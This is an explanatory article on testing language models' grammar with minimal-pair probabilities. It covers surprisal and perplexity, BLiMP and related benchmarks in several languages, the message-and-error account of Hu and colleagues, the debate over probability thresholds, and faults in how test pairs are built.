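# Testing grammatical knowledge in language models with minimal-pair probabilities, and the effects of filtering test sentences by perplexity

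## What minimal-pair scoring is and the terms it uses

Minimal-pair scoring tests what a language model has learned about grammar. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to strings of words. The tester gives the model a minimal pair, which is two sentences that differ in one small respect that makes one grammatical and the other not, such as *The cats annoy Tim* and *The cats annoys Tim*. The model passes the item if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, and its score is the share of items it passes over hundreds or thousands of pairs. The tester compares the probabilities directly instead of asking the model to write an answer.

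*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) describes minimal pairs as the most common way to evaluate the syntactic abilities of large language models. The procedure takes a few lines of code, but it measures probability rather than the grammatical knowledge the tester is interested in.

### Grammaticality, acceptability and probability

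A sentence is grammatical if it follows the rules of the language, even if it is unlikely or senseless. Its acceptability is how good it sounds to speakers, which depends on its grammar, its plausibility and how easy it is to process. Its probability here is the number that a particular model assigns to that exact string.

In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that grammaticality is distinct from probability, using two strings: *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously* and the same words backwards, *Furiously sleep ideas green colorless*. Presumably nobody had ever uttered either, so a statistical model of English should rule out both on the same grounds, yet only the first is grammatical. As *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously* (Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues, 2018) reconstructs the argument, people also say the first with normal sentence intonation and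 remember it after hearing it once or twice, but say the second in a flat, list-like way and have trouble recalling it.

The argument is wrong about these two strings. Sprouse and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of the three-word sequences in each string and got a figure about 38 times smaller for the reversed one. In 2000, Pereira had fitted a different simple model to newspaper text in *Formal grammar and information theory* and found a ratio of about 200,000. So even crude models give the grammatical string a higher probability, though the ratios differ greatly. Chomsky is still right that a sentence can be very improbable and still grammatical, so a low probability is not by itself a sign of bad grammar.

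An ungrammatical sentence can also get a higher probability than a grammatical one. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) found in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, gives *The moon emerge* a higher probability than *The moons emerge*. The first is ungrammatical, but Earth has one moon, so people have far more reason to write about one than about several. Hu and colleagues attribute the result to message probability, which is how likely the content of a sentence is to be expressed, apart from its grammar. Pairing works because a good pair holds the message nearly constant.

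Acceptability also differs from grammaticality. *More people have been to Berlin than I have* sounds fine until one tries to work out what it compares. *The rat that the cat that the dog chased bit died* follows the rules of English, but most people reject it. Human judgments therefore measure acceptability, and the label "grammatical" on a test sentence is a linguist's claim, which those judgments can support or undermine.

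### From tokens to a sentence score

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Common words are often one token each, while a rare word may take three or four. A left-to-right model starts from a marker for the beginning of the text and, at each position, gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, conditional on the tokens so far. To score a sentence, the tester looks up the probability of the token that actually comes next, moves one place to the right, and repeats. The probability of the whole string is the product of these numbers. (Masked models, which fill in blanks using the words on both sides, need a different procedure.)

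Products of many small numbers soon become too small for a computer to store, so testers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log P(w₁ … w_N) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(w_N | w₁ … w_N₋₁)

The bar means "given". This sum is the log-probability of the sentence. It is negative, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the sentence.

The surprisal of a token is its negative log-probability given what precedes it. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, use base-2 logarithms, so surprisal comes out in bits: a token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 has 10. Perplexity turns the average surprisal per token back into an ordinary number:

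perplexity = P(w₁ … w_N)^(−1/N) = 2^(average surprisal in bits)

With natural logarithms, the 2 becomes *e* and the perplexity is the same. A perplexity of 76 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 76 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means a more predictable text.

The example below applies these definitions to sentences from *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018). The probabilities are invented, and all are powers of two to keep the arithmetic exact.

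| Token | Probability in *The author laughs.* | Surprisal (bits) | Probability in *The author laugh.* | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1/16 | 4 | 1/16 | 4 |
| author | 1/512 | 9 | 1/512 | 9 |
| laughs / laugh | 1/1,024 | 10 | 1/16,384 | 14 |
| . | 1/4 | 2 | 1/8 | 3 |
| Whole sentence | 1/33,554,432 | 25 | 1/1,073,741,824 | 30 |

The grammatical sentence has a log-probability of −25 bits and the ungrammatical one has −30 bits. The margin is the grammatical sentence's log-probability minus the ungrammatical one's, which here is −25 − (−30) = 5 bits, so the model gives the grammatical sentence 2⁵ = 32 times the probability of the ungrammatical one. Most software reports natural logarithms, in which the same margin is about 3.47.

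The first two tokens contribute nothing to the margin, because they and their contexts are the same in both sentences. Four of the five bits come from the verb, which is the critical region here, meaning the word or words where the grammatical difference shows. The fifth comes from the full stop, which is a little more predictable after *laughs* than after *laugh*.

Average surprisal is 25/4 = 6.25 bits for the first sentence and 30/4 = 7.5 bits for the second, so the perplexities are about 76 and 181. Since both sentences have four tokens, perplexity and log-probability must rank them the same way. The rankings could differ if the two verb forms had split into different numbers of tokens.

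If we replace *author* with a rarer noun such as *farrier*, with a surprisal of 17 bits instead of 9, and keep the other surprisals the same, the log-probabilities drop to −33 and −38. The perplexity of the grammatical sentence quadruples, from about 76 to about 304, but the margin is still 5 bits. Perplexity measures how predictable a single sentence is, while the margin measures how much grammar (and anything else that differs between the two sentences) changes the log-probability, so either can change without the other.

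Pair accuracy is the share of minimal pairs with a positive margin. Guessing gives 50%. The measure ignores the size of the margin, so a pair that the model gets right by a hundredth of a bit counts as much as one it gets right by twenty bits. Stricter designs have different baselines. Most of the tests that Hu, Gauthier and colleagues assembled require several inequalities to hold at once, and guessing gets only about 25% of their items right.

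### How the method developed

Language models are usually evaluated by their perplexity on text they were not trained on, but this is a crude measure of grammatical knowledge, so researchers had to test grammar separately. Most sentences are simple, and neighbouring words are enough to predict most of what comes next. Marvin and Linzen cite a comparison between two models in which the one with slightly better perplexity made three times as many errors on difficult cases of subject-verb agreement.

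Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, tested subject-verb agreement in sentences from Wikipedia. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a neural network that processes a sentence word by word and retains information from earlier words. After a beginning such as *The keys to the cabinet*, they checked whether the model gave *are* a higher probability than *is*. The noun *cabinet* is an attractor, a noun that stands between the subject and the verb and has the opposite number from the subject. A model that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun would therefore prefer *is*.

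Most of their experiments used networks they had trained specifically to predict the verb's number, and the best-known of these erred in only 0.83% of cases. The language model, trained only to predict the next word, erred in 6.78%, while networks given only the nouns before the verb stayed under 5%. The language model did worse than chance on the sentences with the most attractors, so its overall error rate depended heavily on which sentences were included.

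According to the review *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), Gulordava and colleagues showed in 2018 that LSTMs trained only to predict the next word reach high accuracy on agreement in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. This contradicted an earlier conclusion by Linzen and colleagues that word prediction alone was not enough for learning agreement.

Comparing two verb forms after a shared beginning works only when that one word determines which sentence is grammatical. It doesn't work for *No students have ever lived here* and *Most students have ever lived here*. These sentences differ at the first word, but the violation appears only at *ever*, which needs a negative element before it. Marvin and Linzen therefore compared the probabilities of complete sentences. They built about 350,000 pairs covering agreement, reflexive pronouns such as *himself*, and words like *ever*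 and *any*. Their LSTM got 94% of the simplest agreement pairs right and did poorly on many of the harder constructions.

*BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), made the format standard. It groups 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each into 12 phenomena. A script generated the pairs from linguists' templates. They test agreement and less obvious contrasts, such as *No boy knew fewer than six guys* against the ungrammatical *No boy knew at most six guys*, or *Which bikes is John fixing?* against the ungrammatical *Which is John fixing bikes?* A model's score is its pair accuracy over all 67,000 pairs, based on the probabilities of whole sentences.

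Warstadt and colleagues had 20 people judge five pairs from each set. The majority judgment matched the intended label on 96.4% of the pairs, and individual judgments matched it 88.6% of the time. People cite both figures as "human performance", so a model that scores 90% is above human performance by the individual figure but below it by the majority figure.

Of the four models in the original study, one that used only sequences of up to five words averaged 61.2%, an LSTM 69.8% and GPT-2 81.5%. Accuracy varied widely by grammatical phenomenon. GPT-2 scored 99.6% on reflexive agreement, above the individual human score of 97.5%, but 70.6% on island effects (limits on where a question word can be moved from), where people scored 84.9%.

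Since those scores were published, BLiMP has become a main benchmark in the BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition to train models on roughly as many words as a child hears. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-BERT, a winning entry, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Warstadt and colleagues estimated that GPT-2 used about 8 billion tokens to reach 81.5%. The comparison is loose because GPT-BERT also learns by filling in blanks, but it reached a similar score with far less data.

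The format has spread well beyond English. The MultiBLiMP collection covers subject agreement in 101 languages. For *QFrBLiMP*, Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues (2025) took 1,761 Quebec French pairs from an official language-advice site, had twelve native speakers judge each pair, and tested 77 open models on them. They left out commercial models because those do not expose the token probabilities the method needs.

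*BLiMP-RO* (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, 2026) tests Romanian with 493 handwritten pairs and 5,942 pairs that a large language model drafted and people checked. Both sets cover the same 50 phenomena. On the handwritten pairs, a small Romanian model scored 90% and EuroLLM, a multilingual model about seventy times its size, scored 82%. On the drafted pairs, they scored 94% and 91%, so changing only the pairs narrowed the gap between the models from eight points to three. The test also includes 20 pairs in which both sentences are grammatical but one sounds more natural, so a small part of it measures acceptability rather than grammaticality.

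### The decisions a tester has to make

Minimal-pair scoring first requires access to the model's token probabilities. The tester then picks a grammatical contrast, writes pairs of sentences that differ only in that contrast as far as possible, and checks whether speakers agree with the grammaticality labels.

The tester can score the whole sentence or only the critical region, and can also apply length normalisation, which divides a sentence's log-probability by its number of tokens. In the *author* example, the margin is 5 bits for the whole sentence and 4 bits for the verb alone. Both are positive, but in other pairs the words after the verb can reverse the sign of the whole-sentence margin.

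Many researchers want more than a single overall percentage. To test whether an attractor makes agreement harder, for instance, they must decide which quantities they can fairly compare between sentences with and without an attractor. A sentence with an attractor contains extra words, which change its probability regardless of what the model has learned about verbs.

The tester then decides which items to keep. One possible rule is a perplexity filter, which keeps or drops sentences according to the perplexity or probability that a model gives them. With a cut-off of 200, such a filter would keep *The author laughs* and discard *The farrier laughs*, although the margin is 5 bits in both. If the two margins had differed, the choice of cut-off would have changed the score without any change in the model. Finally, the tester checks the score against other evidence and reports it with enough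 detail about each earlier choice for someone else to repeat the test.

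## Why a paired comparison can reveal grammatical knowledge

A language model gives every string a probability above zero, including ungrammatical ones. Some linguistic theories hold that an ideal grammar would give those strings a probability of zero, but a program that processes real text has to handle mistakes. A tester therefore needs some account of how much a string's grammaticality affects its probability.

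Hu and colleagues supplied one in the paper that contains the moon example. The paper appeared in 2025 and then in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in January 2026. In their account, a writer has a message in mind and puts it into words, usually following the rules of the language but occasionally making an error. The probability of a string depends on how likely the message is and on whether the writer makes an error. If two strings carry the same message, any difference between their probabilities must come from the error.

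### How a string gets its probability

Let *s* be a string and *m* a message. Let G be 1 if the writer expresses the message grammatically and 0 if the writer makes an error. The probability of the string is then a sum over every message and both values of G:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, G) × P(G | m) × P(m)

P(m) is the probability of the message *m*, P(G | m) is the chance that a writer with that message does or doesn't make an error, and P(s | m, G) is the chance that the result is exactly *s*.

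Hu and colleagues assume a one-to-one match between messages and grammatical strings. But two English sentences can describe the same event, as *Sam gave presents to the children* and *Sam gave the children presents* do, and many sentences are ambiguous. Hu and colleagues therefore count the choice of wording as part of the message and treat all the meanings of an ambiguous string as one message. This makes the assumption true by definition, but message probability then includes how common the words and the construction are, as well as how likely anyone is to bring up the subject.

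On this account, a string is grammatical if someone could produce it by expressing some message without error, and ungrammatical otherwise. People can also produce grammatical strings by mistake, such as by writing *The moon emerges* when they mean several moons.

The account also needs an error model, which describes what happens when writers slip. They usually produce something close to what they intended, so Hu and colleagues count the number of single errors, *d*, that separate the intended string from the actual one. Each further error has a small probability ε (epsilon), and at each step the writer can make any of K different errors, all equally likely. For a string *d* errors away from the intended one, this gives

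P(s | m, G = 0) ≈ ((1 − ε)/K) × (ε/K)^(d−1)

The probability of making any error, P(G = 0 | m), is about ε. Multiplying by it gives (1 − ε)(ε/K)^d, the probability that a writer with message *m* produces that particular wrong string. If, for illustration, ε is 1/64 and K is 16, one particular error lowers the log probability by 10 bits (a factor of 1,024), and two particular errors lower it by 20 bits.

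Hu and colleagues define a minimal pair more strictly than "two sentences that differ in one small respect". The grammatical string *s* expresses a message *m*. The ungrammatical string *s′* must be one error away from *s*, and anyone who produced *s′* must almost certainly have been trying to express *m*. In symbols, the second condition is P(m | s′, G = 0) > 1 − δ for some small δ. They call pairs that meet this condition "meaning-matched", even if the strings are more than one error apart.

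### Why the message cancels

Take the grammatical string first, and let *m\** be the message it expresses. Some of its probability comes from writers who meant *m\** and got it right. The rest comes from writers who meant something else and produced *s* by accident:

P(s) ≈ (1 − ε) P(m\*) + (1 − ε) [ (ε/K) P(M₁) + (ε/K)² P(M₂) + … ]

Here M₁ is the set of messages whose grammatical string is one error away from *s*, M₂ the set two errors away, and so on. P(M₁) is the total probability of the messages in M₁. As long as *s* doesn't sit next to some vastly more common sentence, the accidents add very little and can go. That leaves (1 − ε) P(m\*), and since ε is small, the factor in front hardly matters (with ε at 1/64 it is worth about 0.02 bits). So

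log P(s) ≈ log P(m\*)

In words, the log-probability of a grammatical sentence is roughly the log-probability of its message.

The ungrammatical string has no error-free source, so all of its probability comes from accidents. Each additional error makes an accident much rarer, so the messages one error away dominate:

P(s′) ≈ (ε/K) P(M₁′)

M₁′ is the set of messages one error away from *s′*. In a minimal pair, *m\** is one of them. Taking logarithms and writing everything relative to *m\** gives

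log P(s′) ≈ log P(m\*) + log(ε/K) + log[ P(M₁′) / P(m\*) ]

Subtracting this from log P(s) removes log P(m\*) and leaves the margin:

margin ≈ log(K/ε) − log[ P(M₁′) / P(m\*) ]

The first term is the penalty for the error. The second corrects for other messages that *s′* might be a botched version of. If *m\** is the only plausible message, the ratio is close to 1, its logarithm is close to 0, and the margin is just the penalty. With the invented values, the margin is 10 bits, whether the sentence is about an author or a farrier.

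Hu and colleagues treat the ratio in the correction as constant across pairs, which places the ungrammatical string a fixed distance below its partner. Pair accuracy requires only a positive margin, which occurs whenever the messages one error from *s′* are together less than K/ε (1,024 in this example) times as probable as *m\**.

This reasoning describes text that people write, and it applies to a language model only as far as the model's probabilities resemble those of real text. Hu and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume this resemblance for mid-sized models trained on internet-scale text. A model that had not learned subject-verb agreement would not consistently assign lower probability to sentences that break it. If the words were balanced across the test, its margins would be positive about as often as negative.

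### When the assumptions fail

The derivation works only if errors are rare, and about equally rare for every message. But people often make agreement errors after an attractor, such as *cabinets* in *The key to the cabinets are on the table* (an example from Wang, Qiu and colleagues' 2026 paper, *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*). The penalty for such errors is smaller. Hu and colleagues point out that sentences with several nested clauses, like the one about the rat, the cat and the dog, are probably also harder to get right.

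Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) found in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* that two OpenAI models nearly always chose the grammatical sentence, except with nested clauses. People judging nested clauses were right 47.1% of the time, below chance. When people make errors this often, a small or negative margin may mean that the model has accurately learned what people write, including their errors.

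The grammatical string also must not closely resemble a much more common one. *Keep the charge* is grammatical, but a fair share of its appearances in real text are probably misspellings of *Keep the change*, so its probability partly reflects how often people mean the other sentence. The ungrammatical string can have a similar problem when it is two errors away from something extremely common. For example, a mangled proverb may get more of its probability from the proverb than from the nearest grammatical sentence.

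Testers have most control over the assumption that the ratio in the correction stays constant. Compare *Cordelia went to the store herself* with *He went to the store herself*. The second is ungrammatical, but people write about some "he" or "she" far more often than about anyone named Cordelia, and a one-word slip could produce it from either *He went to the store himself* or *She went to the store herself*. Hu and colleagues argue that a language model could assign the second sentence a higher probability and still capture the grammatical difference, because the two sentences also differ in message probability.

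The error model also makes the crude assumption that all K errors are equally likely. Writers drop a final *-s* much more often than they reverse two words, so real penalties vary with the kind of violation. The message still cancels, but a bigger margin on one construction than on another isn't by itself a sign of better knowledge.

### The moon example worked through

Hu and colleagues illustrate the account with the eight strings formed by choosing *the* or *a*, *moon* or *moons*, and *emerge* or *emerges*. Only three are grammatical: *The moon emerges*, *A moon emerges* and *The moons emerge*. GPT-2 assigns these three lower surprisal on average than the five ungrammatical ones, but it also tends to assign lower surprisal to strings with singular *moon*, so *The moon emerge* gets a lower value than *The moons emerge*.

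The equations show how this can happen. Keep the penalty of 10 bits per error, and suppose that the message about the one moon has a probability of 2⁻²⁰ and the message about several moons 2⁻³². (These numbers are again invented, not GPT-2's.)

| String | Main source of its probability | Log-probability (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| *The moon emerges* | one-moon message, no error | −20 |
| *The moons emerge* | several-moons message, no error | −32 |
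| *The moon emerge* | one-moon message, one error | −30 |

*The moon emerge* is one error away from both *The moon emerges* and *The moons emerge*, since a writer could have dropped the *-s* from either *emerges* or *moons*. The first error contributes 2⁻³⁰ to the string's probability and the second only 2⁻⁴², so almost everyone who writes *The moon emerge* meant to write *The moon emerges*.

If the tester pairs the ungrammatical sentence with *The moons emerge*, the margin is −32 − (−30) = −2 bits and the language model fails the item. With *The moon emerges*, the margin is −20 − (−30) = 10 bits and the model passes, even though the penalty for an agreement error is the same in both cases.

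Hu and colleagues count seven minimal pairs among the eight strings, including the one GPT-2 gets wrong, and fifteen meaning-matched pairs, one for every combination of a grammatical and an ungrammatical string. But their own definition allows at most five meaning-matched pairs, because each of the five ungrammatical strings can have at most one message that is almost certainly the intended one. By that standard, *The moons emerge* and *The moon emerge* are not a minimal pair, although they differ by a single letter. To pair sentences correctly, a tester has to judge what the writer of the ungrammatical one most likely meant.

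### Testing the account on 280,000 pairs

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions from the account and tested them on about 280,000 existing sentence pairs in English and Mandarin Chinese. Most of the English pairs came from BLiMP and from SCaMP, which has 67,000 plausible and 67,000 implausible pairs. The researchers scored the English sentences with GPT-2 and Meta's Llama-3-70B, which is more than 500 times as large, and the Chinese sentences with Chinese versions of GPT-2 and Llama.

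The first prediction is that the log-probabilities of the two strings in a pair should be correlated. On the account of Hu and colleagues, the probability of each string depends on the probability of the message they share, so a grammatical sentence with a high log-probability should have an ungrammatical partner with a high log-probability. The correlation should be weaker in pairs whose two strings differ more in meaning. If probability reflected only grammaticality, every ungrammatical string would get about the same tiny probability, however likely its partner was.

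They found a strong positive correlation in both languages. They measured how far apart the meanings were using embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. When they sorted the pairs into ten equal groups by embedding distance, the correlation generally fell as the distance grew.

The result rules out the idea that all ungrammatical strings have similar probabilities near zero. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the account, because the two sentences in a minimal pair share nearly all their words. Even a program that scored sentences only by how common their words are would give the two sentences correlated scores, and the correlation would drop as the sentences shared fewer words.

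The second prediction concerns human judgments and is harder to explain in this way. Suppose a person's rating of a sentence depends on how plausible the message is and how bad the errors are. Subtracting one rating from the other within a pair then removes the effect of the message, as it does for log-probabilities, and leaves the effect of the error. People should therefore rate the two sentences very differently in pairs with large margins.

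Hu and colleagues used 1,883 English pairs from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and 213 Chinese pairs from a syntax textbook. Native speakers had rated each sentence separately on a seven-point scale. The published pairs vary a lot in quality. One pairs a sentence about apples falling to a lower deck with *The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence*. To remove such cases, Hu and colleagues kept only the three quarters of pairs that needed the fewest character changes to turn one sentence into the other.

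The margins correlated with the rating differences in both languages. In English the correlation also weakened as the distance in meaning grew, as the account predicts, but in Chinese it showed no clear trend. Hu and colleagues suggest that the English pairs cover a wider range of distances, that Chinese speakers may base their judgments on somewhat different factors, or that the Chinese embeddings may be poor. The small size of the Chinese set may be enough to explain the result. Splitting 213 pairs into ten groups leaves at most about 21 in each, and a correlation computed from 21 points can easily be off by 0.2. The Chinese data therefore don't support this part of the prediction, but they are only weak evidence against it.

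The correlation with ratings also depends on some violations being worse than others, which the simplest version of the account leaves out. If every pair contained exactly one error and every error had the same effect on probability, all margins would be equal and could not correlate with the ratings. The finding therefore suggests that language models' probabilities roughly match people's judgments of which violations are worse, which a count of passes and failures cannot show.

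Hu, Mahowald and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2024. The lower a sentence's surprisal compared with its partner's, the more people accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for the two OpenAI models. These correlations cover both grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, so they partly reflect that both people and models told the two kinds apart.

### The threshold objection

The third prediction is that probability will separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when they aren't compared in pairs. This matters because critics treat that result as proof that the method doesn't work.

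The dispute began in 2023, when Dentella, Günther and Leivada asked language models directly whether 80 English sentences were grammatically correct and found that the answers were barely better than guessing. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues instead wrote a matched partner for each sentence, compared the probabilities within each pair, and got nearly perfect scores. In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that this changed both the question and more than half of the sentences. They argue that people can judge a sentence on its own, and that a sentence either breaks a rule or doesn't. If surprisal reflects grammaticality at all, in their view, a threshold should separate the ungrammatical sentences above it from the grammatical ones below.

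The best threshold they found in the data of Hu, Mahowald and colleagues classified 60% of sentences correctly for one model and 58% for the other, almost the same as the 59% and 56% those models scored when asked directly. In a companion article that Hu and colleagues quote, they add that if a language model needs a comparison to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, it already differs from humans.

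The account of messages and errors explains why the threshold fails. Take any grammatical string *g* and any ungrammatical string *u*, with messages *m_g* and *m_u*. The difference between their log-probabilities is approximately

log P(g) − log P(u) ≈ log(K/ε) + log P(m_g) − log P(m_u)

The last two terms cancel in a minimal pair but not in a mixed pool, where they can easily be much larger than the penalty.

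If a language model penalizes every ungrammatical sentence by exactly 10 bits, its pair accuracy is 100%. Suppose the log-probabilities of the messages in the test follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 bits, a modest spread for sentences that differ in length and vocabulary. A randomly chosen grammatical sentence is then more probable than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one only 64% of the time, and the best possible threshold classifies 60% of the sentences correctly. This invented example shows that a model that never gets a pair wrong could still produce the 60% in the reply.

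To test this on real sentences, Hu and colleagues pooled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from their English datasets and computed the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. Neither model's AUC exceeded 0.75, even with scores adjusted for length or word frequency. Accuracy on minimal pairs from the same kind of material was about 80%.

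Pair accuracy and AUC are easy to compare because both give the chance that a grammatical sentence scores higher than an ungrammatical one, either its matching partner (pair accuracy) or a random one (AUC). The gap between an AUC of 0.75 and a pair accuracy of 80% is modest, but 0.75 was the highest AUC among all the scores tested. Averaging log-probability over tokens consistently did better than using the raw log-probability, presumably because averaging removes some of the differences between sentences that pairing also removes.

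A threshold on raw probability can't separate grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones, even in principle. A language model's probabilities must add up to 1, so at most a thousand strings can have a probability of 1/1,000 or higher, and only finitely many can reach any other level above zero. But a language has no longest sentence, so it has infinitely many grammatical ones. Infinitely many grammatical strings must therefore have a lower probability than any given ungrammatical string. This is true of every language model, even one that perfectly matched the distribution of English text. Chomsky anticipated this in 1957, when he wrote that ranking strings of a given length by their statistical closeness to English would leave grammatical and ungrammatical strings scattered through the list.

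Hu and colleagues find it puzzling that language models produce almost entirely grammatical text, yet the probabilities they assign separate grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones so poorly. Their equation seems to resolve most of the puzzle. If ε is 1/64, writers follow the rules about 98% of the time, so a model of their text will too. The remaining 2% includes very common sentences with a slip in them, and each of these is more probable than a correct sentence about something nobody mentions.

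### How far the reply goes

Overlapping probabilities do not show that a language model lacks grammatical knowledge, because even a model with flawless grammar would produce them and fail the threshold test.

Comparing paired sentences doesn't remove the difference between people and string probabilities that the critics pointed out. A speaker who hears *The cats annoys Tim* knows that something is wrong without hearing a second sentence. Hu and colleagues answer that a test should suit whoever is taking it, and that nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by its ability to solve a Rubik's cube. This is a good reason to use pairs, but it doesn't show that a language model has anything like the speaker's ability to judge one sentence alone. Evidence for that has to come from something other than string probability. Wang and colleagues found that a simple classifier can use a model's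 internal activations to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences one at a time, as did Li and Kim (2026) in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*.

The critics also assume that grammaticality is all or nothing. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, leaves this open, and if grammaticality comes in degrees, demanding a single cut-off makes little sense. Lappin also reports experiments by Jang and colleagues in which length-adjusted log-probabilities of single sentences correlated with human ratings at 0.72 to 0.79, so unpaired scores are evidently useful. But the ratings measure acceptability, and machine translation introduced the flaws in the test sentences, so the result provides little evidence about whether a model knows any particular rule.

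Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) later took this objection further in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*. They gave eight models 50 ordinary sentences, each with four altered versions. In a sentence about John craving a glass of cold water, for example, the last two words became *cold beer* (less common), *water cold* (ungrammatical), *cold tears* (odd, though tears are drinkable) or *cold laptops* (nonsensical). They reasoned that if probability tracked grammar, the ungrammatical version should raise surprisal the most. The nonsensical version consistently raised it more than the ungrammatical one, and the odd version raised it about as much. They conclude that differences in probability can't by themselves reveal knowledge of syntax.

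Hu and colleagues' account allows for this outcome. Hardly anyone writes about craving a glass of laptops, so the message probability falls sharply, and the equations allow that drop to exceed the penalty for a grammatical error. The paired method only requires probability to drop when a sentence becomes ungrammatical and nothing else changes, even if other changes cause larger drops. The *cold laptops* example doesn't test this because it changes the message while the sentence stays grammatical.

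Still, the experiment shows that a tester cannot infer the cause of a margin from its size. A broken rule and a strange idea can each produce a margin of 10 bits. The tester can attribute the margin to grammar only because of how the two sentences were built, so any flaw in the pairs also affects the conclusion.

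## Writing sentence pairs that differ only in grammar

A test set needs many pairs for each rule, because the model's probabilities for any single pair may depend on the particular words rather than the rule. Most researchers generate the thousands of sentences they need with a program that fills templates or introduces errors into existing sentences. A mistake in a template can invalidate every pair made from it.

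### Four ways to make pairs

Warstadt and colleagues built BLiMP from templates. A template gives the order of the phrases in both sentences, and a script fills each position with a random word from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 entries. They labelled every entry with its grammatical and semantic properties, such as whether a verb takes an object, so that the script could choose words that fit together. The template for *The truck has clearly tipped over* and *The truck has ever tipped over* allows any verb phrase, so the script picks a verb, adds whatever that verb needs, and puts the same phrase in both sentences.

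Templates give close control and an almost unlimited supply of pairs, but preparation is slow. Eight linguists needed about two months to write the 118 templates and the vocabulary for the Chinese test set *ZhoBLiMP* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024). Barbini, Piccini Bianchessi and colleagues (2025) saved some of this work on the Italian test set *BLiMP-IT* by taking vocabulary from a corpus of 2.4 million tokens and tagging parts of speech with software. They still had to mark by hand which nouns are animate (refer to people or animals), and at least two experts reviewed each pair. When they published, they had generated pairs for 18 of their 78 phenomena.

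A tester can also start from sentences that people wrote, as Taktasheva, Bazhukov and colleagues (2024) did for Russian in *RuBLiMP*. They extracted sentences of 6 to 50 tokens from Wikipedia, Wikinews and a collection of digitised books. A parser, a program that analyses sentence structure, then marked each word's grammatical features and which word it depends on. A script searched these analyses for constructions it could make ungrammatical and edited the sentences using rules that three of the researchers had written. For example, it took the Russian for "For the first time an astronaut slept in zero gravity" and put the noun for "zero gravity" in a case that the preposition doesn't allow. The researchers then chose 1,000 pairs for each of 45 contrasts, using a filter based on the tested models' probabilities.

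The Russian set covers negation, tense and word formation as well as agreement, although Warstadt and colleagues had dismissed corpus editing as workable only for agreement. The method needs many restrictions, however. Russian word order is flexible and many word endings are ambiguous, so a sentence edited to be ungrammatical often remains grammatical. The script changes the case only of nouns without adjectives, because an adjective would no longer agree with its noun, which would add a second error. Parser mistakes and scanning errors in the books also get into the pairs.

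Expert-written items avoid most of these problems. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) recommends the LI-Adger dataset, whose examples come from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and a syntax textbook by David Adger. The dataset has 519 sentence types, with eight plausible, handwritten sentences for each. It covers far more constructions than BLiMP, but it is much smaller, and nobody has sorted it by grammatical phenomenon.

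Experts' labels need checking too. One LI-Adger item labels *Sarah accurately counted the change* ungrammatical and *Sarah counted the change accurately* grammatical, but people rated them almost the same, at 1.21 and 1.23 standard deviations above the average. A model that assigns the first sentence a higher probability would be scored as wrong, even though speakers find both acceptable.

The easiest method is to have a language model draft the pairs and people check them, as in most of the Romanian set BLiMP-RO. A language model tends to write sentences that are predictable to language models, which could make the test easier. In the Romanian results in the first section, both models did score higher on the drafted pairs than on the handwritten ones. But the drafted pairs may also have been simpler in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that predictability caused the higher scores.

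### Faults that spoil a pair

Some "ungrammatical" sentences have a second reading that makes them grammatical. BLiMP contrasts *Carlos said that Lori helped him* with *Carlos said that Lori helped himself*, but the second is grammatical if Lori is a man. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on stereotyped links between names and gender. Taktasheva and colleagues had the same problem with Russian nouns for jobs, which can take either masculine or feminine agreement, so they excluded these nouns from the pairs that change a verb's gender.

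A pair is also faulty if its sentences differ in meaning as well as grammar. BLiMP pairs *Rose wasn't disturbing Mark* with *Rose wasn't boasting Mark*. The second sentence is ungrammatical because *boast* can't take a person as its object, but the two verbs also differ in meaning and frequency, so the error isn't the only thing that affects the margin.

In a more extreme case, the Russian set's script turns *She left the bag on the table* into *The bag left her on the table*, which Taktasheva and colleagues count as a violation because the verb requires an animate subject. The English translation is grammatical but absurd, and a model could pass the Russian item using only the fact that bags don't leave people anywhere. The change of meaning makes this item easier, but it made the Cordelia example from the previous section harder, so loosely matched pairs can raise or lower a score.

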